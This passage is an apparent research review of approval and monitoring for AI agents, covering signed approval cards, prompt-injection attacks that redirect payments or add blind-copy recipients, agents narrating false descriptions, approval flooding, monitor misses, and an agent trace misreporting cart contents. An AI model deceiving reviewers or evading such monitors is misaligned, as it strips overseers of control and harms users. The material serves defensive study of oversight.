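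Step 7 binds the approval to the exact call. If the agent then submits account 9042 instead of 3187, the new digest doesn't match the approved one, and the gateway doesn't run the call. Europe's dynamic linking rule similarly binds approval of a bank payment to its amount and payee, whereas Agent Step-Up covers every value in the call.

All of this fails if the agent can get around the gateway. An agent that knows the password for the payment service can pay account 9042 directly, and no card will appear. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this problem. In its protocol, the closest predecessor of Agent Step-Up, the user signs an approval for one exact operation, and a separate custodian holds the password or key and carries out the operation. A hijacked agent can propose operations but has no password or key to carry them out itself. Kodathala and colleagues credit *SUDP* with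 the idea of binding, and present their own contribution as the attacks and measurements around it.

### Seven requirements for an approval

The researchers test an approval system against seven properties. The examples in the last column apply them to the bookkeeper's firm.

| Property | What it requires | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing under the agent's control can read, forge, give, cover up or reuse the approval | The agent answers "yes" in the chat where the bookkeeper was supposed to answer |
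| Binding | The call that runs is the call the user's device signed | The account number changes after the bookkeeper approves |
| Single use | An approval expires, and permits at most one execution | The agent pays the same 480 euros twice |
| Trusted display | Trusted software draws the card from the call, apart from one box labelled as the agent's text, and different calls produce different cards | The prompt describes a payment to a thief as a payment to Brandt Paper |
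| Verifiable record | Anyone with the user's public key can check that the user's device signed this call | After a theft, nobody can establish what the bookkeeper approved |
| Limited permissions | A standing permission covers only calls that match every approved value, except values it leaves open within a stated limit | Permission to pay Brandt Paper also works for another payee |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by asking again and again | The bookkeeper refuses ten requests and accepts the eleventh |

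Whether an approval is independent of the agent depends on where it takes place, not on how advanced the technology is. A fingerprint reader on a computer the agent controls doesn't make the approval independent.

Standing permissions deserve some caution because they let later actions run without a new prompt. A user of Agent Step-Up can grant one by ticking "allow similar" on a card. The gateway, not the agent, writes the permission, and the user's phone signs it together with the approval. The permission may let an amount vary up to a maximum, or the wording of a message vary up to a certain length. It always fixes any recipient, account, web address or file path, and it expires after a set time or number of uses.

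### Six rules for drawing the card

A card can contain every value of a call and still mislead, because the agent chose many of those values. Agent Step-Up therefore follows six rules:

1. **Show the type of each value and put text in quotation marks.** The setting *true* and the word "true" would otherwise look the same, and two different calls could produce one card.
2. **Make hidden characters visible and shorten long values.** An agent could otherwise push the harmful part of a command off the screen with blank characters. On one test card the gateway replaced 3,000 blanks with a short marker giving their number, which left the command after them in plain view. Long values end in a button that expands them, with a warning.
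3. **Keep the agent's labels apart from the gateway's.** An agent can name a value "Target" or "Verified by client". The card puts such names in a separate section and starts each one with "arg.", so that they don't look like the gateway's own headings.
4. **List everyone and everything affected in the title.** This includes every recipient, account, web address and file path, so that a second recipient can't sit unnoticed in a minor field. The gateway also checks whether each recipient is new.
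5. **Flag commands that contain program code.** The name of the program that runs the code, such as `python`, reveals nothing about what the code will do.
6. **Close the agent's explanation by default and label it untrusted.** The explanation may be false, and the reviewer should see the facts first.

The second and third rules respond to weaknesses the researchers found in existing software. When they sent a message through the Model Context Protocol's question form, 400 blank characters and text that imitated trusted labels reached the user's program unchanged.

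The card can't show whether account 9042 belongs to Brandt Paper, but rule 4's check for new recipients could help because it uses the gateway's own history. If the firm has always paid Brandt Paper at account 3187, the card would flag 9042 as new. The same flag would appear if Brandt Paper really had changed banks, so the bookkeeper should phone the supplier rather than refuse the payment outright.

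Rule 5 has a similar limit. The card warns that a command contains code but does not explain what the code does, so a person can approve a dangerous command even when the screen shows every character.

### The hidden blind copy

One test shows how much the source of the text can matter. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker has hijacked, sends the email but adds a blind copy to an address the attacker controls. Its narration accurately describes the file, the boss's address and the subject line but omits the blind copy.

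The gateway's card for the same call has both addresses in its title. Below it is a warning that there are two recipients, and the list of values includes the blind copy. The agent's sentence appears in the box marked untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues gave the narration and the card to 15 language models acting as reviewers. All 15 approved the email when shown the narration and refused it when shown the card. One model justified its approval with "The action matches the user's request exactly". Given the card, it objected that the email would go to "a recipient the user never requested".

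The models' input also included the user's original request, which named one recipient, so they only had to detect that the card named two. A bookkeeper whose only source for an account number is the attacker's invoice has nothing else to check the number against.

### Attacks after approval and false descriptions

To compare designs over thousands of trials, the researchers replaced the human reviewer with programs that follow fixed rules. One program compares the whole card with the correct answer and never makes a mistake. Another checks only the prominent fields and misses some differences, such as 20% of changes to the name in an email address and 5% of switches to a plainly different web host. A third treats the agent's text as true whenever it is on the screen. The researchers assumed the error rates, so the results can help compare designs but can't predict what people will do.

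Binding produced the clearest results. The researchers tried four attacks that begin after an approval: changing the call's values, using an approval twice, stretching a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. Each attack succeeded every time against a system in which approval covered a whole session, but none succeeded against Agent Step-Up with a reviewer who reads the prominent fields.

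For false descriptions they used AgentDojo, a public collection of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing agents. They combined its ordinary tasks with its malicious ones into 609 pairs and replayed the necessary tool calls. In each pair, the agent described the action the user wanted and requested the malicious one. The malicious action went through at the following rates:

| What the reviewer sees | Reviewer who compares the display with the task | Reviewer who believes the agent's text |
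|---|---|---|
| The agent's narration | 54% | 54% |
| The full card, including the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| The full card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |
| Only the payee and amount | 5% | 18% |

The drop from 54% to 3% is a best case, because this reviewer knows the right answer and checks everything. The remaining 3% consists of actions that the gateway's policy allows without asking, such as fetching a web page. In a separate test of false descriptions, the reviewer who reads only the prominent fields approved every attack when shown the narration and 10% when shown the card.

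In the right-hand column, where the reviewer believes the agent's text, a card with the correct facts was no better than the narration alone because the reviewer could still read the false explanation. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%.

People who use the card wouldn't ignore the facts completely, as this program does, but they do accept plausible stories, such as the one about the supplier that has changed banks. An explanation can be useful when the agent is honest, since the card doesn't show why the agent requested the action. Agent Step-Up compromises by keeping the explanation box closed until the user opens it. Until somebody tests the box on people, it seems safer to leave it out of prompts for payments and other serious actions.

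### Language models as reviewers

Some products already pass approvals to a language model. The larger test with the 15 models, which came from nine vendors, used 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as one for an unusually large amount that the user had really asked for. Each model judged every request from the narration, from the card, and from the card without the agent's explanation, four times each. As mentioned earlier, the models caught far more attacks from the card than from the narration, but they also refused more harmless requests:

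| What the models saw | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's narration | 70% | 100% |
| The card with the agent's explanation | 2% | 84% |

Every model caught more attacks with the card. The weakest model caught 90% with the card and several caught all of them, whereas the best model caught 52% from the narration.

The fall in legitimate approvals is partly due to how the test was built. To avoid using real documents, the researchers had filled the body of many emails and uploads with a placeholder, which appeared on the card but not in the narration. In 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, the stated reason was that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the models would have turned down about 2% of harmless requests instead of 16%.

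The placeholders can't explain the gain in security. The models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss. But the refusals do point to a practical difficulty, because a longer card gives the reviewer more to object to, and real tool calls contain many odd-looking but harmless values.

When the models were shown the card, the agent's explanation had little effect on their decisions. Removing the explanation changed at most two of the 34 decisions for any model. People may fall anywhere between these models and the simulated reviewer who believes everything the agent writes.

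The models did worst when the attacker had replaced a value with a similar one, such as an account number with swapped digits. They caught 88% of these attacks from the card. People did much worse in the Queensland banking experiment, where they missed 61% of one-digit changes, though the two tests differ in many ways.

### What the formal proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the system in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that a certain kind of attack doesn't exist. In the model, the agent chooses every tool call and writes every explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, and can open any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that a call runs only if the user approved that call, that each approval runs at most once, and that an outsider can verify what the user's device signed. The researchers ran the same checks on weaker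 designs to test whether the method could find flaws, and Tamarin found the attacks they expected.

The first of these guarantees depends on three assumptions:

- The reviewer decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the real user can register the first phone. Otherwise, the agent could register a device of its own and approve its own calls. Agent Step-Up requires a one-time code for registration, which reaches the user outside the agent's channels.
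- The approval page is honest, meaning that it displays the same call that it asks the phone to sign.

When the researchers removed any one of them, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first, the agent explains a call as sending 5 to Alice when it sends 500 to an attacker. The user reads the explanation and approves, and the phone produces a valid signature for the payment of 500, much as the signing devices did at Bybit.

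The proof does not show whether the person reads the card, which is the most important question for a human reviewer. It also covers only a model of the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of code that implement it. For instance, the model assumes that different calls always produce different cards, and the researchers checked this in the real program with automated tests.

The third assumption is necessary because an attacker who took over the gateway's page could display one call and have the user's passkey sign another. A passkey is a signing key that replaces a password and is stored on the user's phone or another device. Like FIDO authenticators that have no display, the device doesn't show what it signs.

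Browsers may be able to close this gap for payments. Under W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard, the browser itself shows the payment details, in a way a malicious website can't bypass, and includes them in the signed data. A bank can then check what its customer saw. The draft doesn't help with sending emails or deleting files. Lindemann (2024) points out in *Revised txAuthSimple extension* that there is "no way to show and approve non-payment transactions", although the first version of the passkey standard included an option for the device to display text.

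In *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, Lindemann (posting as rlin1) suggested letting either the device or the browser show the text. Another contributor closed the proposal, but Lindemann has since proposed the idea again. For now, most passkey approvals of agent actions depend on the web page showing the action accurately.

### The second device and repeated requests

The phone made no measurable difference in the experiments. The researchers tested a version without a phone or a signature, in which trusted software displayed the same card on the agent's own computer. It gave the same result as the full system in 137 of 140 comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The three exceptions occurred because this version didn't offer standing permissions.

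The tests never allowed the agent to tamper with the computer's display, so the phone had no tampering to protect against. The phone would matter if the agent could rewrite the program that draws its prompts, or if a firm needed a signed record to settle a dispute. A trusted prompt on the computer's own screen may well be enough for an agent that can't change the software around it.

The standing permissions had mixed effects. For a reviewer who read the prominent fields, they reduced one attack's success rate from 20% to zero, because the gateway enforced the approved recipient. For a careless reviewer, who approved 30% of cards without reading them, they raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click on "allow similar" also approves later actions.

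Repeated requests were harder to stop. Agent Step-Up allows one pending card per session, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute and locks an agent out after three refusals. Even so, an agent that kept sending different harmful requests got one approved in 45% to 60% of sessions, compared with 100% when the limits were off. The limits reduce the number of attempts, but an agent can still succeed within a few. If a reviewer overlooks one bad request in five, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with over 99% for 30 attempts.

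Shortening the card to make it easier to read may remove information the reviewer needs. When the agent described its actions honestly, a display with only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. An email has no amount, and its text or an extra recipient may cause the harm.

Asking less often has a similar drawback. In a simulation of growing reviewer fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. But most of the successful attacks under the second policy used actions that no longer required approval. Which policy did better also depended on the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation can't be used to decide how often a real system should ask.

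An approval card can't stop an action that the policy allows without approval. In one test, ten $50 payments were each below the approval threshold, and all of them went through until the researchers added a limit on the total. Hossain and colleagues describe the more general problem of a permitted action that completes a workflow the user has forbidden.

### When the agent clicks on a web page

Agent Step-Up needs a tool call that contains the important values, but an agent's click on a web form doesn't contain them. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that reconstructs the action from the form. Before the click, trusted code reads where the form will send its data and what each field contains, including invisible fields. The browser displays the result outside the web page, where the page can't alter it, with "Deny" as the default.

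One test page has a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers 5,000 to an attacker. A prompt that repeated the button's label would ask the user to approve saving a draft. The card instead shows a transfer, the amount and the real recipient. A page can change its form after the user approves, so the browser checks the recipient and amount again in the data it is about to send.

In tests with several models controlling the browser, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without any approval prompt, 72% with a prompt based on the button's label, and never with the card. Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before. The reviewer was again a program that refused everything the card marked as high risk. The browser therefore flagged every attack in the test, but a person might click through the same warning.

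The browser raises the risk level if the recipient or amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction. An instruction like "Pay Brandt Paper's latest invoice" contains neither an account number nor an amount, so the card would show the bookkeeper the same warning for a legitimate payment and a diverted one. The study reports no wrongly blocked tasks, but in its legitimate examples the user had already specified any outside recipient or amount.

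### Approval in ten agent runtimes

Many developers rely on an existing runtime, a software package that handles an agent's tool calls and pauses. Kodathala and colleagues checked ten of them, running tests on nine and reading the code of the tenth. They didn't test proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code or Cursor. Several properties don't apply to every runtime, so the totals differ:

| What the researchers checked | Result |
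|---|---|
| Does the approved call run unchanged? | Yes in three of eight approval mechanisms, partly in one, no in four |
| Can one approval run an action twice? | Yes in five mechanisms, if someone restores an earlier saved state |
| Is there a limit on approval requests within a run? | None in the seven mechanisms where they could measure it |
| Does the runtime produce a signed record that outsiders can check? | None does, judging by the documentation and code |

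In five runtimes, a single model turn created 20 pending approvals at once. Most also left the prompt's appearance entirely to the developer. Only one came with a card that shows invisible characters and limits text length.

These are the default settings, and a developer could fix several of the gaps without a phone or a new protocol by drawing the prompt from the stored call, running that same call and accepting each approval only once. The audit covers particular versions, and later releases may differ, but an update doesn't necessarily fix a known problem. Earlier work had reported that one runtime let someone replace the values of an approved call, and the researchers could still do so in its latest release.

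Two systems designed specifically for approvals, Google's protocol for agent payments and Microsoft's approval design, did much better at binding. Both rejected every attempt to change an approved action. The display remained the weaker part of Google's protocol. Its sample card shows a name the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's ID number. Two merchants can therefore look the same to the person approving the payment, even though the software can distinguish them by ID number.

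## Logs, step summaries and consequence statements

Even when the card shows every value correctly, the reason to refuse an action may not appear in the tool call. In the auditor example from Hossain and colleagues, the user had allowed "summary totals only", but the hijacked agent filled report.csv with raw invoice rows before asking to send it.

The last tool call contains the email tool, the auditor's address and the file name. An honest agent that had put only the totals in report.csv would have made the same call, so a card showing only these values would look the same in both cases. The earlier argument about identical text applies here too, even though trusted software wrote this text and all of it is true.

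A careful reviewer could open the file and see the rows, but that might not help if the agent had reworded the data, encoded it or deleted parts of it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes the same point about software that inspects only outgoing text, and proposes tracking which records the agent has read.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative if a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the action to earlier steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that reading a database is harmless on its own, but reading it and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. A payment to a forbidden recipient is a local violation, because the reviewer can recognise it from the call alone.

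Even a complete log of one agent's actions may not be enough. In another of their examples, an agent on the advisory side of a financial firm reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they may breach the barrier between the two departments. Detecting such a breach requires both agents' records.

### How the ledger tracks data

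Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen with a monitor behind it, to deal with cumulative violations. The monitor relies on a trusted recorder, which logs the tool calls the agent actually makes, along with their values, the files involved and their effects, and it never reads the agent's narration. The design assumes that an attacker may control the documents the agent reads but can't change the user's restriction, the recorder or the software that releases actions.

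From this record, the monitor works out each file's ancestry, meaning the data that went into it. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor applies this rule:

ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ …

The new file keeps at least the combined ancestry of every input the recorder captured, even if the agent used only part of an input. The agent therefore can't remove sensitive data from the history by copying it into a file with a harmless name.

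Ancestry alone would not be enough in the auditor example, because honest totals also come from the raw rows. The monitor also needs a record of what the agent did with the rows, and here the record includes an entry showing that the agent selected raw rows for the file.

Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the expected effect with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts:

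- *Unknown* means that the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- *Violation* means that the action would break the restriction.
- *Allowed* covers everything else.

The monitor first checks that the record is complete, so a gap doesn't count as permission. By contrast, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental tracker that treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label a tool, the omission counts as permission. Microsoft lists this among the tracker's limitations and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

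Cautious tracking can stop harmless actions, as an example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, the tracker treats its reply as possibly containing information from either. Only Alex had access to both, so the agent can't send Marco a reply on its own. This restriction prevents a leak, but it applies even if the reply doesn't mention sales.

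*Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for restrictions that spread to a result from data that did not flow into it. In a test with one agent, its method removed half of the label creep but had misses in 3.9% of episodes. A less cautious method produces fewer unnecessary prompts but is more likely to drop a restriction that mattered.

### What the reviewer sees

The ledger's screen follows four principles:

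1. Repeat the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the record, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
3. Combine the pending action with the relevant history in one statement of its consequence.
4. Link every claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the auditor example, the restriction is at the top, followed by the file's history and a card with the pending transfer. The consequence statement is directly above the buttons. It begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and then states that the agent would send this file to the approved auditor. It doesn't call the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction, "summary totals only". The reviewer can also open the two highlighted events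 that the statement is based on.

An ordinary log contains all these facts too, but the ledger also links the entry about the rows, the entry about the file and the request to send the file. Someone reading a log would have to make those links themselves.

### The study of 80 reviewers

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The workflows had up to 12 steps, and two thirds of the harmful requests were cumulative violations.

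| What the reviewers saw | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact values, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

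Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The exact values helped even though they couldn't reveal the cumulative violations. The third screen added both the log and the user's restriction, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the further drop of 11 points. If repeating the restriction accounts for much of that drop, a product could get the same benefit by adding one line.

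The log and the ledger gave reviewers the same facts, so comparing them tests the design most directly. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. Each group had only 20 people, who judged six harmful requests each, so a few careless reviewers in one group could have produced the difference of ten.

After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a small increase in unsafe approvals. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

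The effect on harmless requests is just as uncertain. Reviewers approved 103 of 120 with the ledger and 105 with the log, and the interval for the adjusted difference ran from 10.9 points lower with the ledger to 7.5 points higher. The ledger could be leading reviewers to reject a meaningful amount of legitimate work without the study detecting it.

Reviewers took about five seconds less per decision with the ledger than with the log, though the interval for that difference only just excluded zero. They rated the two about equally demanding. Both screens were much more work than a short description. At the study's median times, 40 requests would take about 22 minutes with the ledger and 11 with short descriptions.

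When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may compress a long chain too much, and that a small diagram or step-by-step derivation might work better. The sample is too small to prove that the ledger doesn't help with these violations, but the result is discouraging because reviewers most need help with long chains.

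### Violations the monitor missed

The reviewers in this study always had correct consequence statements. In a real product, the monitor would first have to find the consequences, so the researchers tested it separately on 120 cases that broke the user's restriction. It flagged 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. In 120 matching harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

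The monitor found 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. The 120 violations were five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so they were less varied than 120 separate scenarios would be. The monitor found only 60 of the 80 cumulative violations when the researchers used a fixed set of attacks adapted to it, and 51 when parts of the record were missing.

They also removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. It found 48 of the 80 cumulative violations without the links between files. Without the user's restriction, it found 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the user's specific restriction.

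The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small open-weight models, blocking both violations and unknowns cut the number of runs with harmful effects from 52 of 120 to 6 for one model and from 58 of 120 to 7 for the other. Each model completed only four fewer harmless tasks. But when the record had gaps, blocking every unknown reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. A firm whose tools keep poor records would have to accept either many blocked tasks or many unexplained actions.

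### Errors in Magentic-UI's long traces

The ledger compresses a record that the agent didn't write. Many products instead compress the agent's trace, a running account of its plans and actions. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent operates a web browser, shows screenshots next to the agent's descriptions of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people could find errors in such traces.

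The three studies had 12 participants each, all of whom worked at a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Working with the agent, they got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of whether an aquarium's annual pass was worth buying. Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who also relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reading everything.

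Most of the errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. Even a complete trace is of little help if it contains false statements. In the pizza task, one participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

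### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right, and they could still consult the full trace. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
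|---|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| A short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| A checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best but took longest. It listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with choices the agent had made on its own, such as assuming that a museum member would bring no guests. The comparison is weak because each summary came with a different set of three tasks, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier to judge.

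Participants' comments about their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked sensible; one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart clearly shows whether an agent followed a sensible plan, but an agent can follow one and still read the wrong price at one step.

Participants also found it hard to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it. They opened the full trace eight times when using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the linked text. On average, they ranked the full trace best of the four for checking an answer but least pleasant to use.

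### Faster checking and more confidence in wrong answers

The third study combined the checklist with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary interface. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Checklist linked to the trace |
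|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The rise in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface so, in the terms used for approvals, the new interface did not lower the unsafe rate. The two extra correct judgements came from participants rejecting two fewer right answers.

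The new interface did change how confident people were. With the ordinary trace, participants were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a low rating was a useful sign that an answer needed another look. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The study is small, and the interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers barely excludes zero, but such a rise is worrying in a tool meant to help people find errors.

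The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand to match the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick even when the trace wrongly described it as complete. The interface therefore presented the agent's unreliable account as the result of a check. One participant said that with the tick mark, the system "just seems like it's 100% confident".

Hossain and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the ledger. They compared people's stated confidence with their results using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better. The score was 0.143 for the ledger, 0.164 for the log and 0.210 for the short description. The source of the summaries may explain why the two studies differ, since every ledger statement was correct while some of Magentic-UI's ticks were false. The tasks and participants differed too, so the studies can't show whether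 it does.

### Completeness against readability

Shorter displays don't always make people worse at finding errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that a model had extracted from science articles. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the facts wrong. One group saw the whole article and took an average of 45.8 seconds per correct judgement, while another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the fact and took 33.0 seconds.

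The averages imply that people accepted roughly 26% of the wrong facts with the whole article and 19% with the paragraphs. With the paragraphs, they also accepted fewer of the correct facts, about 84% instead of 91%. They may have rejected facts that the three paragraphs didn't contain enough evidence to confirm. A third group, which had a model's explanation instead of the source, was faster still but accepted about 60% of the wrong facts.

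Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, so that measure alone would not have shown these differences. Selecting passages and explaining the answer both save time, but readers of selected passages still have to draw the conclusion themselves. The ledger is between the two because it states the effect of an action but leaves the reviewer to compare that effect with the restriction.

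A better layout can also improve both speed and understanding. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's recorded actions as a diagram and marks failed ones in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten traces. They got 95% right in an average of 44.0 seconds with the diagram, compared with 76% in 99.7 seconds with the ordinary log.

That is a large improvement, but people knew from each question what to look for, whereas someone approving an action has to work out what might be wrong with it. Red marks also help only with failures the software can detect, and the software counts copying forbidden rows into a file as a success.

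People often don't know which evidence to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied checks. Participants left 43 of 71 such faults unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check. But in 23 cases they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, for instance by testing a charge together with its refund, but in five of those they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. Participants therefore had trouble selecting the right evidence more often than interpreting it.

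A consequence statement makes that selection for the reviewer, which could help but also means the reviewer has to trust it. Suppose the monitor fails to connect report.csv with the raw rows and writes that the file contains approved totals. A bookkeeper reading a log might have noticed the entry about the rows, but one who reads this reassuring statement may see little reason to open the links to the evidence.

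Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the summary is one more thing reviewers have to trust. They call for a study of how many reviewers catch deliberately wrong or incomplete statements. Until someone runs it, the 24.2% unsafe approval rate applies only to a ledger whose statements are correct.

They also suggest that the monitor block clear violations and send the unknown cases to a person. The prompt would state which evidence is missing. If the record didn't show how the agent had made report.csv, for example, the bookkeeper would learn that before approving the email and know to open the file.

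## Permission prompts and automatic review in coding agents

The ledger helps when the reason to refuse an action is spread over several steps. A coding agent's permission prompt can be easier to judge, because it contains the exact command, and some commands are plainly dangerous on their own. If people still approve such a command, it can't be because the display was false or incomplete.

Anthropic ran this test in 2026, before it stopped asking most users of Claude Code to approve each action.

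### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

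Only 143 testers refused the command (13.6%), which makes the unsafe approval rate 86.4%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The published counts imply the following overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

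Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier may have been harder for people to catch too.

The dangerous text was on the screen every time, so the testers must have failed to read it or to recognise what it meant, but the study can't show which. Fatigue or habit probably played a part, since testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. Fatigue also can't be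 the whole explanation, because testers allowed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts and plainer language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the day's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these actions and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required.

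Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study deserved a refusal, so participants soon had reason to be alert. The session took about 11 minutes, and each prompt described the action in ordinary words. Participants in the two studies also had to make different judgements. Nobody wants a command that destroys their files, but many users would probably welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved.

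### Why users reject plans but approve commands

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work.

The 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in a hundred were harmful. The 39% for plans doesn't prove that people are good at spotting dangerous plans either. A developer who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different design, and asking for another version takes little effort at that stage. A plan is also written in ordinary language and arrives when the developer is already thinking about the task, while a command interrupts them in the middle of it.

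Developers' priorities may also matter. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about when they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the agent's direction and approach, which developers are most ready to judge.

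Respondents who reviewed code closely were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

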